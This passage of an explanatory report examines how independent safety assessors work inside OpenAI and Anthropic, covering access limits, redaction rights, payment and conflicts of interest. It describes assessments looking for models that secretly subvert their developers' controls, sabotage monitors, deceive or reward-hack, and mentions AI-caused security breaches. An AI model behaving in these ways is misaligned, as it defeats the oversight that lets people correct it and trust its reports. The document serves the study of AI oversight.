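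Such an agreement protects a philosopher better than it would an interpretability researcher. Carlsmith doesn't need approval to share his general views on AI risk, but a researcher who finds something alarming in Claude's activations has learned it through work at Anthropic, and under the same terms would need the company's approval to share it.

Publication rules differ between companies. Carlini left Google DeepMind partly because he was frustrated by difficulties in publishing research there, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). He moved to another AI company, so he apparently didn't think the problem was the same everywhere.

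Employees often receive part of their pay in company shares, which creates a conflict of interest that is hard to deal with. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable with this. The reader argued that someone who judges whether a model is safe should not lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected their decisions and that they had never noticed themselves thinking about the shares when arguing for something commercially costly. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

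Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest but decided to take the shares for now and reconsider later. He cited their value for donations as well as personal reasons, such as helping his family and being free to change careers. One commenter wrote that Anthropic matches early employees' gifts three to one, on up to half of their shares. At that rate, an employee with shares worth $1 million could donate $500,000 of them, and Anthropic would add $1.5 million. This is a good reason to accept shares, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because the amount the charity receives depends on Anthropic's success until the charity sells the shares, and the donor presumably cares about the charity.

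Carlsmith notes that an employee who refuses shares and is paid only in cash may still avoid making trouble to keep the salary. People also tend to absorb the views of those they work with. He hopes that having published his opinions before he joined will help, and he plans to stay in contact with people who disagree.

Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. They may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticize the company, and other organizations lose them. Carlsmith agrees that this is a real problem and that he is adding to it. Anthropic hires over a third of the fellows in its program, which adds to the concentration, but the program also brings in people who might never have worked on safety.

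When a well-known critic joins a company, the public might also take this as a sign that the company can be trusted. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to prevent this. He writes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

Benton thinks the political will to slow down won't appear while the most advanced systems are "invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its models without the public finding out. He therefore wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for companies' safety plans, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them.

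Researchers who move to an independent organization no longer have a conflict of interest over shares or a need to defend an employer, but they lose the everyday access that made the work on Claude's internals possible. METR can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or is legally required to allow it, and the terms of that access determine how much an outside assessor can find.

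## OpenAI's embedded assessors: outsiders working inside a company

Outside groups have mostly tested AI models through external interfaces, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late. The problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. A model can also do harm inside the company before release. Some risks also depend on the company's own practices, such as whether it monitors its models everywhere it uses them.

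An *embedded assessor* is an outside researcher who, under an agreement with a company, works inside its premises and systems to examine its models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced such agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Four assignments

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of most of the work:

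| Organization | What it will examine | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Models, training records, test results and behavior that monitors flagged |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
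| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | The tests, transcripts, chains of thought and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Model internals |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI has given them four claims to check: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

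Claims like these are much easier to disprove than to confirm. One transcript of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the third claim. But suppose models attempt subversion in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. If Apollo reads 1,000 sessions chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of finding no attempts. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless Apollo can search a large share of the records.

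METR's first assessment covers a single training run, but METR decides what to investigate within it and can conduct its own experiments. METR will look especially for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire has the only assignment that centers on model internals. Its interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor training runs and find the causes of problems. The other three assessors will rely mainly on what models wrote and did, and on OpenAI's documents. Goodfire's work could matter for Apollo's fourth claim, because activations might reveal a plan that a model never writes down.

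However, Goodfire's findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but outsiders may still learn less from this part of the pilot than from any other, even though it examines the models' internals most closely.

### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for Transluce's staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December 2026. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also read some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from its safety cases. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that a safety case is a structured argument that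 a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and that it must state its assumptions and the risks that remain.

Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to agree, since a long list of refusals would make it look bad. Publishing refusals doesn't help if the assessors never learn that a relevant document exists.

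Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though the company pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security concerns, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if removals significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

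Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception work well on three released models but miss most of the deception by an internal one. The public report could describe only the three successes. Transluce has disclosed the restriction, so careful readers will know not to apply the report to internal models, but they won't learn that the tests failed on one. Yet harm from internal models is one of the main reasons Apollo gives for having embedded assessors.

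The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over OpenAI would read about the failure. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first talks to its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and the Committee. It can also take concerns to the Committee directly. Transluce doesn't say what happens if it still disagrees after that.

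The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### Conversations, conflicts and time to fix problems

Under an extra rule in Apollo's agreement, its assessors can publish what they learn from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it can't find one, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

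This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an employee's accurate account out of the report when no record supports it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. The two reasons may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a company is likely to regard evidence of a serious weakness as confidential.

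OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. During a cooling-off period, a person who has finished an assignment can't take certain jobs, such as one at a competitor. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that companies worry assessors will take secrets to rivals. The assessment itself is also at risk, since researchers often move between these organizations, and someone who hopes to work for OpenAI may hesitate to criticize it.

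One idea under discussion in October was to ban reviewers from working at two AI companies at once. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a ban might force it to choose between them or keep separate teams. The ban would protect secrets better but make it harder to compare the two companies' safety practices from the inside.

OpenAI's principles from September, which Constantin describes, also provide for a period of responsible disclosure, which would give AI companies time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published. This is common in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. It makes less sense when the finding is that a company ignored its own safety rules, because outsiders can't exploit that and the delay mostly benefits the company.

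### Was this the access that Altman promised?

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics say the pilot falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

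Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would therefore have to do it with the company's knowledge.

Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for running a voluntary pilot, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the pilot fulfills a different promise, which AI companies made in the White House Accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but that pledge is much easier to keep.

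OpenAI replied that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In a statement to NPR, it said no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Few employees can read everything in a large company, but they can usually follow up a surprising result by asking a colleague or searching old messages. An assessor who has to request each step may not discover which questions to ask. A pilot is still a reasonable way to begin.

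By December 4, Apollo was complaining publicly. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that it might be unable to reach a definite result. Assessors who see only one part of training can't confirm that the rest didn't encourage subversion.

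The assignments are also shorter than some researchers recommend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A four-month assignment would cover one full quarter, and a six-week assignment only about half of one.

Distrust grew when OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They were accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to have embedded evaluators. They may have broken a confidentiality rule and could still be right about where the company is heading. Outsiders can't easily judge the accusation because they can't see the information involved.

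One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so his job included explaining the company's systems to outsiders. After the pilot's announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Whatever happened in his case, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell assessors.

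### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic had announced its own program a month earlier, on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gives a METR team what the company, like Altman, calls employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) puts the team at six people. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, whereas at OpenAI, Apollo needs approval for the people it talks to.

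Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR had worked under much weaker terms shortly before. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced the new program. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions.

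A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to avoid a dispute. Nothing suggests this happened here. The reviewers also saw only what Anthropic chose to write about itself, so they could check its reasoning but not whether the report omitted something important.

METR had far more information for two reviews published on November 5. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data about how AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But even with this access, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic by saying it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

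In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers state that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is sensible, since a safety review that speeds up the whole industry could do more harm than good. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

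| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 20 review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November 5 reviews of Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose this |
| METR's team at Anthropic, as announced | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can | No veto; can require redactions in set categories |
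| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |

The second and third rows don't match. In October, Anthropic described narrow categories of permitted redactions, but METR's November reviews describe a right to redact any non-public information. The reviews may have had their own agreement, or the categories may be broader in practice than they sound.

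Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, may not have as much freedom as METR. Stan reports that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation but says it shouldn't work this way. Anthropic also told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. Two people told Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5.

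### Goodfire's commercial interests

Goodfire has more complicated interests than METR and Transluce, which are nonprofits. It's a startup whose investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and OpenAI has also considered buying it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

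Turning down more than $5 billion suggests that Goodfire cares about its independence, though a startup might also refuse because it expects to be worth more later. Its interests now conflict. It may want OpenAI as a long-term customer, which gives it a reason to be agreeable. But one of its investors would benefit if OpenAI looked careless, and finding a problem that ordinary monitors had missed would advertise Goodfire's platform.

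None of this shows that Goodfire would distort its results. Its study of preference training used public data and models, so other researchers could repeat the work and catch a mistake. At OpenAI, only people with access to the same models can do that, so readers will have less protection against both honest and biased errors.

OpenAI also takes a risk by letting Goodfire, a company partly funded by a competitor, examine its models during training. This gives OpenAI a legitimate reason for strict confidentiality, though it also makes Goodfire's findings harder to check.

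### Contractors, assessors and auditors

Assessors, evaluators and auditors differ in who pays them, who decides what they investigate, and who decides what to publish, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The following cases are typical, but real arrangements often mix them.

| Role | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The company | The company | The company |
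| Assessor | The company, or the assessor's own funders | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The assessor, subject to redactions |
| Auditor | Often the company, under outside rules | A law or professional standard | The auditor or a public authority, under those rules |

OpenAI's earlier agreements with outside testers were closer to the first row. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that call the tester a "Supplier". OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results. Testers could use their own methods, but they needed written approval to publish. The contracts also treated their own terms as confidential, so the right to explain such terms to readers is an improvement for Apollo and Transluce.

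Even when no payment is involved, a company can still control what outside assessors publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one.

Transluce fits the second row, since it takes no payment and controls its report, apart from redactions and the ban on internal-only results. METR also fits it, and has more freedom at Anthropic than Transluce has at OpenAI. Goodfire is closer to a contractor, because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers fix problems, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may still be the most useful of the four to OpenAI, but the public shouldn't treat its presence as an independent check on the company.

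None of the four is an auditor in the sense of the third row. OpenAI decides whom to invite, what they can see and whether they come back. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those regulators have legal powers, though, and a bank can't end their examinations. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, so a government examiner at an AI company might have more power than METR or Transluce but tell the public less.
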